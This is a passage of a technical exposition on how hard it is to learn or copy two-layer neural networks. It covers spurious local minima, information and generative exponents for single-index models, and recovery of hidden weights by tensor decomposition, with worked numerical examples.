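Even with well-behaved data, gradient descent can end in a spurious local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for such minima in a very favourable setting. The target was a plain sum of k ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. They used a formula for the exact average error over all Gaussian inputs, so there was no shortage of data. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of target and student widths up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a verified spurious minimum.

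| Target width | Student of equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

The targets resemble random ones, because random weight vectors in high dimension are nearly at right angles. Safran and Shamir proved that almost all such random targets with 6 to 20 neurons have spurious minima when the student has the same width.

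A student trapped at a spurious minimum can still approximate the target well. At width 20, the average squared error at these minima was about 0.066, which is about 1% of the variance of the target's output (about 6.8), even though the student had not recovered the weights.

In one of the minima at width 6, five of the student's neurons nearly match their counterparts in the target, and the sixth points roughly away from its own. The five tilt slightly towards the missing direction, which compensates for it and holds the sixth in place. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sorted the minima into families by the number of such reversed neurons, each with its own error level. They simulated training from 10,000 random starts for a target of width 17. When the student had the same width as the target, runs often ended at one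 of these levels, but with two extra neurons, nearly all reached an error close to zero. Extra neurons destabilise the families with few reversed neurons first, and families with more can persist.

Adding a neuron can turn a spurious minimum into a saddle point, from which some direction leads downhill. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) describes splitting one neuron into two that point the same way and add up to the original. The network still computes the same function, but the two neurons can now move apart, which can provide the downhill direction. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that less symmetric minima need more added neurons to become saddle points.

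Extra width does not always remove spurious minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a target with two inputs, three neurons and positive output weights for which a student of any width from three upwards has a spurious minimum. Giving the student a trainable linear term b·x removes these minima. Each ReLU is the sum of t/2 and |t|/2, and the linear term fits the t/2 parts, so the neurons have to match only the |t|/2 parts. Their proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, covers targets with positive output weights whose weight vectors all lie in one plane, and students at least as wide as the target. It guarantees that every local minimum with non-negative output weights matches the target exactly, but not that gradient descent reaches such a minimum quickly, since descent can be slow even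 when there are no spurious minima.

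## One neuron: how the nonlinearity sets the data needed

Even a single neuron can be hard to copy. Suppose the target is y = σ(w·x), which statisticians call a single-index model, where σ is the nonlinearity and w has length 1. With standard Gaussian inputs, z = w·x is also a standard Gaussian, and the observer's main task is to find the direction of w. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) that exhaustive search finds this direction from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, whatever the nonlinearity. Fast algorithms can need far more examples, and the nonlinearity determines how many.

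### Splitting a neuron into Hermite polynomials

For a single Gaussian variable, the pieces of the Hermite expansion are the Hermite polynomials. The first four after the constant are

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The product of any two different ones averages to zero, and the square of Heⱼ averages to j!. Dividing Heⱼ by √(j!) gives a polynomial hⱼ with variance 1, and

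σ(z) = c₀ + c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + …, where cⱼ = E[σ(z)hⱼ(z)].

For j ≥ 1, cⱼ² is the amount that degree j contributes to the variance of the output.

Since ReLU is zero for negative z, its coefficients need only averages over the positive half of the bell curve. There z, z², z³ and z⁴ contribute 1/√(2π), 1/2, 2/√(2π) and 3/2, so

- c₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399
- c₁ = 1/2
- c₂ = (2/√(2π) − 1/√(2π))/√2 = 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282
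- c₃ = (3/2 − 3 × 1/2)/√6 = 0.

All higher odd coefficients are also zero, because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2 and |t| is even.

The coefficient c₁ makes a ReLU neuron easy to copy, because the average of y·x is c₁w, the w/2 found earlier. With n examples, the average also contains random error. Each of its d coordinates has an error variance of about E[y²]/n = 1/(2n), so the squared length of the error is about d/(2n), while the squared length of the signal w/2 is 1/4. With d = 1,000 and n = 20,000, the error's squared length is about 0.025, and the cosine of the angle between the estimate and w is about 0.95. If d doubles, doubling n keeps the accuracy the same.

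### The information exponent

If c₁ = 0, the average of y·x is zero for every w, so it can't be used to estimate w. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent to measure how far this problem extends to higher degrees. For a single neuron, it is the lowest degree ℓ ≥ 1 with cℓ ≠ 0. It is 1 for ReLU, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z.

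They studied one-pass gradient descent, which uses each example for one small step and then discards it. Suppose the student is a neuron σ(v·x) with v of length 1, and let m = v·w be its overlap with the target. The average product of the two outputs is

c₀² + c₁²m + c₂²m² + c₃²m³ + …

The student improves by increasing this quantity, but its slope near m = 0 is roughly m^(ℓ−1). A random start in d dimensions has an overlap m of about 1/√d, so the slope there is about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2). For d = 1,000 and ℓ = 3, that is 0.001.

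In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this slope to estimate roughly how many examples are needed. Averaging the gradient over n examples leaves a random error of length about √(d/n), so the overlap between the averaged gradient and w is about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2) × √(n/d). The step helps only if this exceeds 1/√d, the overlap a random vector would have with w, which requires n to be at least about d^(ℓ−1).

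The theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues gives the same rate. One-pass gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if ℓ = 1, d log d if ℓ = 2, and d^(ℓ−1) if ℓ ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. When ℓ ≥ 2, it uses almost all of the examples in the initial search for a noticeable overlap. After that, on the order of d examples are enough to align the student with the target.

### Transforming the labels

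The target y = z³ − 3z has information exponent 3, so one-pass gradient descent needs about d² examples. But the observer can change the labels before looking for a pattern. Squaring them gives

y² = He₆ + 9He₄ + 18He₂ + 6,

which contains a degree-2 part. The average of y²(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, is therefore 36wwᵀ, and its leading eigenvector is w or −w. The sign of the original labels shows which.

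A different transformation exposes a degree-1 signal. The value of z³ − 3z never exceeds 2 when z is below 2, so a label above 2 means that z is above 2. The observer can keep only the examples with such labels, about one in 44, and average their inputs, which gives about 2.37w plus random error. With d = 1,000 and 20,000 examples, about 455 remain, and the cosine between their average and w is roughly 0.85.

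The generative exponent k* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Damian and colleagues, who introduced it, show that k* is 1 or 2 for every non-constant polynomial, and 2 exactly when the polynomial is even. An even target gives the same labels for w and −w, so no transformation can create a degree-1 signal. The polynomial z³ − 3z is not even, so its k* is 1, although squaring the labels lowers the exponent only to 2.

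Their example with k* = 4 is σ(z) = z²e^(−z²). Each positive label below the maximum comes from two values of z², one on either side of 1. For instance, a label of 0.3 comes from z² = 0.489 with probability 0.605, or from z² = 1.781 with probability 0.395. Given this label, the average of z² is exactly 1, the same as it is without the label. This is true for every label, so no transformation of the label reveals a degree-2 signal.

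Making w just 5% longer breaks the cancellation and lowers k* to 2. But the new degree-2 signal accounts for less than 0.5% of the labels' variance, and the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth, bounded nonlinearities for every value of k*. But Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, describe targets with k* above 2 as mostly fine-tuned, with parity functions (products of signs) the main exception. Typically, k* is 1 for targets without symmetry and 2 for even ones.

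### The rate, and what it assumes

Damian and colleagues give a fast algorithm that needs on the order of d^max(1, k*/2) examples. For k* = 4, it transforms the labels with a function T and averages the matrices

T(y) · (|x|² − d − 4) · xxᵀ,

plus a multiple of the identity. It takes the leading eigenvector as a first estimate of w and then refines it. The factor |x|² − d − 4 varies by about √(2d) from one example to the next, so each entry of the average has a random error of about √(2d/n). A d × d matrix of such errors has a largest eigenvalue of order √d × √(2d/n), or about d/√n. The part of the average that points along w does not shrink as d grows, so it stands out once n is on the order of d².

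The table compares the rates for d = 1,000. It omits constants and all logarithmic factors except the log d in the second row. The last column assumes that the information exponent equals k*, as it does for z²e^(−z²).

| k* | Exhaustive search | Fast algorithm of Damian and colleagues | One-pass gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
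| 6 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 10¹⁵ |

Damian and colleagues prove that fast statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, need d^(k*/2) examples. They also prove that polynomials of the data with degree around (log d)² cannot distinguish a target neuron from unrelated labels with fewer examples. Nobody has proved that every fast algorithm needs this many, and if the labels are exact, lattice algorithms can learn some periodic neurons with fewer.

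The low-degree conjecture is false in its general form. It holds that when low-degree polynomials fail at a problem, all fast, noise-tolerant algorithms fail too, and researchers often treat the first failure as evidence of the second. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a related prediction about algorithms with longer running times. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then constructed random graphs that low-degree polynomials cannot tell apart from uniformly random ones, although a fast test based on the rank of a matrix can, even after noise replaces a small fixed fraction of the edges. Their hidden structure is built from an error-correcting code. A neuron with noisy labels has no obvious equivalent, so the construction does not suggest a faster way to copy one. But a low-degree bound alone does not show that every fast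 algorithm fails.

### Why reusing examples helps gradient descent

With squared error, the gradient contains the label only as y times a function of the input. One-pass gradient descent therefore has no access to y² or other transformations, but using an example twice provides them. The first step adds a multiple of y·σ′(v·x)·x to the student's weights, where σ′ is the derivative of σ. If η is the step size, then on the same example the neuron next receives

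v·x + η · y · σ′(v·x) · |x|²,

and |x|² is close to d. The neuron's input now depends on the label, so the next gradient contains y², y³ and higher powers.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues tested this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), using the target z³ − 3z with d = 5,000, batches of 15,000 examples and a single ReLU neuron as the student. The student had a clear overlap with w after two steps when trained repeatedly on the same batch, but learned nothing when given a fresh batch at every step. For the even target He₄, neither method made progress, and they prove that no fixed number of steps is enough for even targets as d grows.

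*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that using each example twice reduces the number of examples needed to about d^max(1, k*−1), but only if the first step is large. If the first step is small, the extra powers of y are too weak to matter, and the information exponent again determines how many examples are needed. With a large first step, about d examples are enough for any fixed polynomial target, up to logarithmic factors, because k* is at most 2 for polynomials.

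For even targets, reusing all the data at every step can remove the logarithm too. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares this full-batch training with one-pass training. For y = z², full-batch training to maximise the correlation between labels and outputs still fails with far fewer than d log d examples, because a few very large labels dominate the average. Capping the quadratic function at large values makes on the order of d examples enough for full-batch training, while one-pass training still needs d log d.

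For k* ≥ 3, using each example twice leaves a gap between d^(k*−1) and d^(k*/2). Chen and colleagues closed it by changing how a network with one hidden layer is trained. At each step, they make many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron and average their gradients, which largely cancels the copies' random errors but keeps the signal along w. They also change the loss function so that it transforms the labels. On the target z²e^(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts for k* = 4.

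The method differs a lot from ordinary training. The learner must know k* to choose the student's nonlinearity. For k* = 4, the theorem also uses about d^2.5 copies per neuron, or 30 million at d = 1,000. The theorem shows that a gradient method can reach the best known rate, but not that standard training does.

### Several hidden directions

A network with several neurons depends on several directions of the input, and a learner can sometimes find them one after another. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, give the example

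y = s₁ + s₁s₂s₃,

where each sᵢ is the sign of wᵢ·x and the three directions are at right angles. Finding all three at once from the product term takes about d^1.5 examples. But the average of y·x reveals w₁ straight away. The learner can then compute s₁ for every input and multiply the label by it. Because s₁² = 1, this gives 1 + s₂s₃, which has a degree-2 signal, so about d examples are enough in total.

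*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) turns this idea into a general exponent. At each stage, the learner treats the directions it has already found as part of the label and looks for the lowest degree that reveals a new one. The generative leap exponent, also written k*, is the highest degree needed at any stage. On the order of d^max(1, k*/2) examples are again enough for a fast algorithm, and low-degree polynomial methods need about as many. The learner doesn't have to know how the label depends on the hidden directions. The algorithm builds a matrix from all pairs of different examples, giving more weight to pairs with similar labels, and takes its leading eigenvectors. Pairing each example with itself would add terms that hide the signal until the number of examples reached about d^((2k*−1)/3).

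The parity function sign(z₁z₂⋯zᵣ) has k* = r when its directions are at right angles. With 10 directions, learning it takes about d⁵ examples. But for any fixed target, almost every linear transformation of the hidden inputs makes k* at most 2. Damian and colleagues also prove that k* ≤ 2 for every ReLU network, of any depth and with or without biases. Finding the hidden directions to accuracy ε then takes at most C·d/ε² examples.

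The constant C depends on the network and can be enormous. Damian and colleagues give a target, which is not a ReLU network, and conjecture that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of directions. After finding the directions, the learner still has to fit a function of them, and general methods for this can take a number of examples exponential in r, though independent of d.

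### Noise and width

Strong noise can create a gap between exhaustive search and fast algorithms even when k* = 2. Defilippis and colleagues study even neurons with labels y = √λ·σ(z) + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 and λ is small. Their noise sensitivity exponent β is the smallest power for which

E[σ(z)^β · (z² − 1)] ≠ 0.

If σ has a quadratic part, β = 1. He₄ has none, but its square does, so β = 2. The signal in the β-th power of the noisy labels is only about λ^(β/2), and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the signal. The best algorithm in a broad iterative family therefore needs on the order of d/λ^β examples, while exhaustive search needs about d/λ. With λ = 0.01 and β = 2, these are 10,000d and 100d, ignoring constant factors. Values of β above 2 exist but are rare, and Defilippis and colleagues found none among polynomials of degree below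 20.

The same exponent affects wide networks without noise. In an evenly weighted sum of k neurons, each neuron contributes about 1/k of the variance, and the others act like noise on its signal until the learner identifies them. Exhaustive search can separate the neurons with about kd examples, but for even nonlinearities the fast algorithms studied need about k^β·d. ReLU has a quadratic part, so β = 1, and Defilippis and colleagues find no such gap when β = 1. Their calculation lets d grow first and k only afterwards, so it does not contradict the simulations of Barbier and colleagues, which stalled with width proportional to d.

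### Inputs that are not Gaussian

These results assume Gaussian inputs. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz extend the analysis to any distribution that is the same in every direction, whatever the spread of input lengths. They replace Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics, the corresponding functions on the surface of a sphere. If Sⱼ is the squared strength of the signal at degree j, a method that uses this degree needs about d^(j/2)/Sⱼ examples and a running time of at least about dʲ/Sⱼ.

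The degree that needs the fewest examples may not be the fastest. Suppose d = 10,000, the degree-1 signal has S₁ = 0.001 and the degree-2 signal has S₂ = 1. Degree 1 needs 100,000 examples and 10 million units of time, while degree 2 needs 10,000 examples and 100 million units of time. The bounds suggest that in such cases no algorithm achieves both the fewest examples and the least time, but they apply only to the same restricted classes of algorithms as before. They also don't cover activations with a few extreme coordinates, because these don't look the same in every direction.

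### Where common neurons fall

By Stein's lemma, the average of y·x for a ReLU neuron is w times the neuron's average slope. That slope is positive whatever the bias, so k* = 1. The same argument covers sigmoid and tanh, which always slope upwards. GELU and SiLU, the smooth relatives of ReLU used in many language models, dip slightly for negative inputs, but without a bias each equals t/2 plus an even function. The average of y·x is then exactly w/2, so k* is again 1.

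In the gated feed-forward block described earlier, a single hidden unit computes, for example, y = SiLU(u·x)·(v·x). If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the average of y·x is about 0.21v, so the observer can recover v and divide each label by v·x. This leaves SiLU(u·x), a single neuron with a degree-1 signal. A gated unit on its own is therefore about as easy to copy as two ordinary neurons.

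In the full block, however, the average of y·x mixes the contributions of all the units. There are more units than input dimensions, so their hidden directions would normally span the whole input space. Finding that span therefore doesn't narrow down the directions, and the copier has to separate the individual units.

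## Recovering the hidden weights by tensor decomposition

The average of y·x combines the weight vectors of several neurons, but tensor decomposition algorithms can find each wᵢ separately in polynomial time, using averages of y times higher-degree polynomials of x. Most of these algorithms work only if the weight vectors are linearly independent, and they become less accurate as the vectors get closer to being dependent.

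### The moment identity

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is a tensor with two. The tensor w^⊗t has t indices, and each of its entries is a product of t coordinates of w. For t = 2 it is the matrix wwᵀ. The degree-t moment tensor of a network is

M_t = E[y · He_t(x)],

where He_t(x) is an array that extends the Hermite polynomials to several variables. He₁(x) is x itself, and He₂(x) is xxᵀ − I. The entries of He₄(x) include x₁x₂x₃x₄, (x₁² − 1)(x₂² − 1) and x₁⁴ − 6x₁² + 3.

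Stein's lemma, which turned the average of y·x into an average gradient, extends to every degree: M_t equals the average of the t-th derivative of f. Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, built their algorithm on this fact. Each time we differentiate σ(w·x), the chain rule brings out another factor of w. After t times the result is w^⊗t multiplied by a single number that depends on x, and averaging turns that number into a constant. If every wᵢ has length 1 and there are no biases, all neurons share the same constant C_t, so

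M_t = C_t · (a₁w₁^⊗t + … + a_k w_k^⊗t).

C_t is the nonlinearity's Hermite coefficient of degree t multiplied by √(t!). For ReLU, C₁ = 1/2, C₂ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, C₃ = 0 and C₄ ≈ −0.399. *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2017) points out that the third-order tensor of a ReLU network without biases is therefore zero. An observer who needs a tensor of order higher than two has to go to at least order four.

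### Why a matrix is not enough

Suppose the target has two inputs and two neurons, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and a₁ = a₂ = 1. Then M₂ is 0.399 times the identity matrix. Every other pair of perpendicular unit vectors, such as (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), gives the same matrix. The same kind of rotation makes it impossible to recover the weights of quadratic neurons.

The fourth-order tensor is different for the two pairs. If we leave out the constant C₄, the tensor's first entry is 1⁴ + 0⁴ = 1 for the original pair and 0.8⁴ + 0.6⁴ = 0.5392 for the rotated one.

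Unequal output weights would help in this example by making w₁ and w₂ the only eigenvectors of M₂. But hidden weights are rarely perpendicular. Janzamin and colleagues note that a matrix can identify only perpendicular components, while a tensor of order three or more can also identify components at other angles. A d × d matrix also has rank at most d, so it can't separate more than d neurons.

### A worked example

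To extract the weights from M₄, the observer picks a unit vector u as a probe and contracts the tensor with it twice, which means multiplying by the coordinates of u along two of the four indices and summing. Each wᵢ^⊗4 becomes (wᵢ·u)² wᵢwᵢᵀ, so the result is an ordinary matrix. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same contraction for tensors of any even order. The observer doesn't have to compute M₄ first. With s = u·x, the contracted matrix is the average of

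y · [(s² − 1)(xxᵀ − I) − 2s(xuᵀ + uxᵀ) + 2uuᵀ].

For the two-neuron target and the probe u = (0.8, 0.6), dividing by C₄ leaves the diagonal matrix diag(0.64, 0.36). Its eigenvectors are the hidden weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The probe separates them because it lies closer to w₁ than to w₂. A probe halfway between them would give a multiple of the identity again, but a random probe almost never does.

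Eigenvectors are determined only up to sign, and M₄ is the same for w and −w, so the decomposition leaves the signs of the weight vectors undetermined. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the observer can use the directions, the output weights and the average of y·x to find the signs.

Now let w₂ be (0.995, 0.1), only 5.7° from w₁. The same probe gives a matrix with the rows (1.365, 0.073) and (0.073, 0.007). Its leading eigenvector lies between the two weights, 3.1° from w₁. The eigenvectors can't match the weights, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular and these weights are not.

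Jennrich's algorithm, a standard method for decomposing tensors, solves this problem with a second probe. If A and B are the matrices from the two probes, the eigenvectors of AB⁻¹ are w₁ and w₂, whatever the angle between them. With (0.6, 0.8) as the second probe, the eigenvalues are 1.78 and 1.60, and the algorithm recovers both vectors exactly.

The recovery is exact only if A and B are. If sampling error adds 0.001 to every entry of A, the estimate of w₁ points 17° away from the true w₁, three times the angle between the two weights. With perpendicular weights, the same error moves the estimates by less than 0.2°. The difference comes from inverting B, which has an eigenvalue of only 0.002 when the weights are nearly parallel, so the inverse can magnify errors about 500 times. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples.

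The condition number κ measures this difficulty. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the weight vectors. κ is 1 for perpendicular unit vectors, about 20 for the nearly parallel pair, and infinite for linearly dependent vectors.

### Power iteration and the first guarantee

Janzamin and colleagues gave a complete algorithm for one-hidden-layer networks. It finds the hidden weights by decomposing the third-order tensor, the biases by a Fourier method, and the output weights by linear regression.

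Before the decomposition, the algorithm changes coordinates so that the weight vectors become perpendicular. It then starts from a random vector u, contracts the tensor with u twice, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats with this new vector as u. If the neurons have equal coefficients, each round squares u's overlaps with the weight vectors, up to scale, so the largest overlap soon far exceeds the others. Starting from (0.8, 0.6) with the perpendicular weights above, the ratio of the smaller overlap to the larger falls from 0.75 to 0.56, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.01 in four rounds. For Gaussian inputs this takes about nkd operations per random start, because the computation never stores the tensor.

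With s_max and s_min as the largest and smallest singular values of the weight matrix, the main terms in the number of examples are

(k d³/ε²) · s_max²/s_min⁶,

for an average squared error of about ε². The last factor is 1 for two perpendicular unit vectors and about 16 million for the nearly parallel pair. This is a number of examples that is sufficient, and the algorithm may succeed with fewer. For comparison, Janzamin and colleagues cite an older, computationally inefficient method that needs only about kd/ε².

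The proof requires a nonlinearity that satisfies σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), as the sigmoid does, and whose third derivatives don't average to zero, so it does not cover ReLU. The observer must also know the probability distribution of the inputs, which needn't be Gaussian.

Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, prove that the number of examples and the running time needed to recover the weights must grow at least in proportion to the condition number κ. Learning only the network's outputs may avoid this dependence, since merging two nearly parallel neurons with output weights of the same sign hardly changes the function.

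### A tensor start with a gradient finish

The factor d³ comes from estimating a d × d × d tensor. Zhong and colleagues avoid it when the network has fewer neurons than inputs. For ReLU, M₂ is a combination of the k matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, so its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the same k-dimensional space as the weights. The observer projects every input onto that space and estimates a k × k × k tensor. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, this reduces the tensor from a billion entries to a thousand. ReLU's third-order tensor is zero, so the algorithm contracts M₄ once with a random vector and uses the result instead.

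This stage needs about d/ε² examples, multiplied by a polynomial in k and κ. Because the 1/ε² factor grows quickly as ε shrinks, Zhong and colleagues use the tensor estimate only as a starting point and refine it by gradient descent. Close to the true weights, the squared error curves upwards in every direction, and with exact labels each step reduces the remaining distance by a fixed fraction. The total number of examples then grows with log(1/ε). Improving ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 1.5 times as many examples, compared with 100 times as many using the tensor estimate alone.

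The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, exact labels, no biases and linearly independent weight vectors, so k can be at most d. It also needs a smooth nonlinearity such as max(0, t)². For ReLU itself, the paper proves that the tensor start works and that the error surface has the right curvature near the target, but not that gradient descent converges.

The gradient stage depends on another condition number, λ, which is the product of all k singular values, each divided by the smallest. λ can be enormous even when κ is small. For example, if 50 of 100 singular values are twice as large as the other 50, κ is 2 but λ is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. The bound is polynomial in λ, so it may be useless for wide networks.

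In simulations with five neurons, κ = 2 and up to d = 100 inputs, the number of examples needed to recover every weight vector to within 1% grew roughly in proportion to d. With ten inputs and 10,000 examples, gradient descent converged fastest from the tensor initialization. It also converged when the output weights were given and only the hidden weights started at random, but not when both did.

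Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, extended the method to sigmoid networks whose output is the probability of a yes/no label. They also removed the earlier theorem's requirement for new examples at every gradient step. Their bound on the number of examples grows as d log²d · K⁵ · (κ²λ)², where K is the width. Because yes/no labels give only noisy information about the network's output, the recovered weights are never exact, and their error with n examples falls roughly as √(d/n).

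### Changing the loss function

Ordinary training is also a form of tensor decomposition. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, expand the average squared error between a target with unit weight vectors wᵢ and a student with unit weight vectors vᵢ and output weights αᵢ. Apart from a constant, it equals

c₀²·D₀ + c₁²·D₁ + c₂²·D₂ + …,

where cₜ is the Hermite coefficient of the nonlinearity and Dₜ is the sum of the squared entries of Σaᵢwᵢ^⊗t − Σαᵢvᵢ^⊗t. Minimising the error therefore means fitting all the moment tensors at once with the same vectors. As Safran and Shamir's experiments showed, gradient descent on this loss often stops at a spurious minimum.

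In simulations, Ge and colleagues found that gradient descent did reach the true weights if the student used only the degree-2 and degree-4 parts of ReLU. They couldn't prove this, so they designed a different loss with a proof. Its main term is

Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_{j≠l} (wᵢ·vⱼ)²(wᵢ·v_l)².

This expression is large when two student vectors overlap with the same target vector. For perpendicular targets with positive output weights, it is zero when every student vector matches a different target vector, up to sign. The observer can estimate it from examples without knowing the wᵢ, because it is an average of y times a degree-4 polynomial of x. On its own, this term has spurious minima when the largest output weight is more than twice the smallest. Adding a small second term that favors lining up each vⱼ with a single wᵢ removes these minima, and a third term keeps the lengths of the vⱼ near 1.

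Every local minimum of the combined loss closely matches the target's weight vectors, up to order and sign, and gradient descent reaches such a minimum from any starting point. The number of examples needed is polynomial in d and 1/ε, with an unspecified exponent. The main theorem is for perpendicular weight vectors, where κ = 1, and extends to linearly independent ones. It requires positive output weights of comparable size and no biases.

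### Adding biases

Biases change the constant in front of each neuron's term. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, show that for t ≥ 2, neuron i contributes

(−1)ᵗ · aᵢ · He_{t−2}(bᵢ) · φ(bᵢ) · wᵢ^⊗t,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. This can vanish for some neurons and not for others. The fourth-order term contains bᵢ² − 1, so a neuron with a bias of 1 or −1 is missing from M₄. The third-order term contains bᵢ, so only neurons without a bias are missing from M₃. Consecutive Hermite polynomials never have a root in common, which means that every neuron appears in at least one of the two tensors. The algorithm decomposes both with Jennrich's method and merges the results.

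The coefficients of the terms then give the biases and output weights. For example, a neuron with output weight a = 2 and bias b = 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.704 in M₂ and −0.352 in M₃. Dividing the second coefficient by the first and changing the sign gives the bias, 0.5. Dividing 0.704 by φ(0.5) = 0.352 gives the output weight, 2.

Neither this method nor any other can recover neurons with very large biases. A neuron with b = 5 is inactive on about one input in 3.5 million, so in practice it is a linear function. Several such neurons add up to a single linear function, and no realistic sample is enough to separate them. Awasthi and colleagues recover the neurons with moderate biases and fit a linear function to what remains. The student has at most two more neurons than the target.

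If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the number of examples needed is polynomial in the width, d, 1/ε, 1/s_min and a bound on the size of the parameters. The theorem does not give the exponents, but the number of examples needed just to estimate a degree-t tensor is proportional to dᵗ.

### More neurons than inputs

More than d vectors in d dimensions are always linearly dependent, but their tensor powers can be independent. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) are dependent, but replacing each vector (a, b) with (a², ab, b²) gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.36, 0.48, 0.64), which are independent. Jennrich's algorithm can work with these longer vectors by treating pairs of indices in a higher-order tensor as single indices.

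In general, w^⊗ℓ has C(d + ℓ − 1, ℓ) distinct entries, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. This number is therefore the most neurons whose ℓ-th powers can be independent. An adversary can still choose weights whose powers are dependent, but the random perturbation of smoothed analysis breaks the dependence. Here it adds an independent Gaussian number with variance τ²/d to each hidden weight, which moves each weight vector by a distance of about τ. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for any fixed ℓ, their algorithm succeeds with high probability on networks with up to

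0.99 · C(d + ℓ − 1, ℓ)

neurons, using a number of examples and a running time that are polynomial in d, the width, 1/τ and the size of the parameters.

For d = 100, this allows 99 neurons with ℓ = 1, 4,999 with ℓ = 2 and 169,983 with ℓ = 3. But the algorithm needs tensors of order 2ℓ + 1 and 2ℓ + 2. The larger tensor has order six and 10¹² entries with ℓ = 2, and order eight and 10¹⁶ entries with ℓ = 3. The method runs in polynomial time for each fixed ℓ but quickly becomes impractical as ℓ grows. The guarantee also applies only to networks with one hidden layer, since Daniely and colleagues proved that a random perturbation does not make deeper networks easy to learn.

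If the weight vectors are linearly dependent, the observer may not be able to determine their signs. Suppose w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, as for three equal-length vectors at 120° to one another. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the sum of the three neurons is the same function whether the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃ or their negatives. The student can still copy the network's behaviour by including a neuron for each sign and fitting the output weights by linear regression.

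### When the outputs are vectors

An observer of a secured block sees a vector of outputs. Each coordinate is a different weighted sum of the same hidden neurons, so each has its own matrix M₂, made from the same wᵢwᵢᵀ with different coefficients. Two of these matrices can replace the A and B that came from two probes. If the weight vectors are linearly independent and no two neurons affect the outputs in the same proportions, Jennrich's algorithm can recover the hidden weights from second-order averages alone, without a fourth-order tensor. Biases cause no terms to vanish, because He₀ is always 1.

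The papers on vector outputs make stronger assumptions. Bakshi and colleagues study ReLU networks without biases whose hidden and output weight matrices both have rank k, so there must be at least k outputs. With Gaussian inputs and exact labels, their algorithm recovers both matrices exactly, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. It first finds good approximations and then solves a system of linear equations that the true weights satisfy. The number of examples is polynomial in d, the number of outputs and the condition numbers of both matrices, and does not depend on ε. With noisy labels, the recovery is approximate and the bound on the number of examples depends on 1/ε.

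When the network has fewer outputs than neurons, the number of examples and the running time their algorithm needs both grow as κ^O(k). The later tensor method of Awasthi and colleagues runs in polynomial time even with a single output, but it recovers the weights only approximately.

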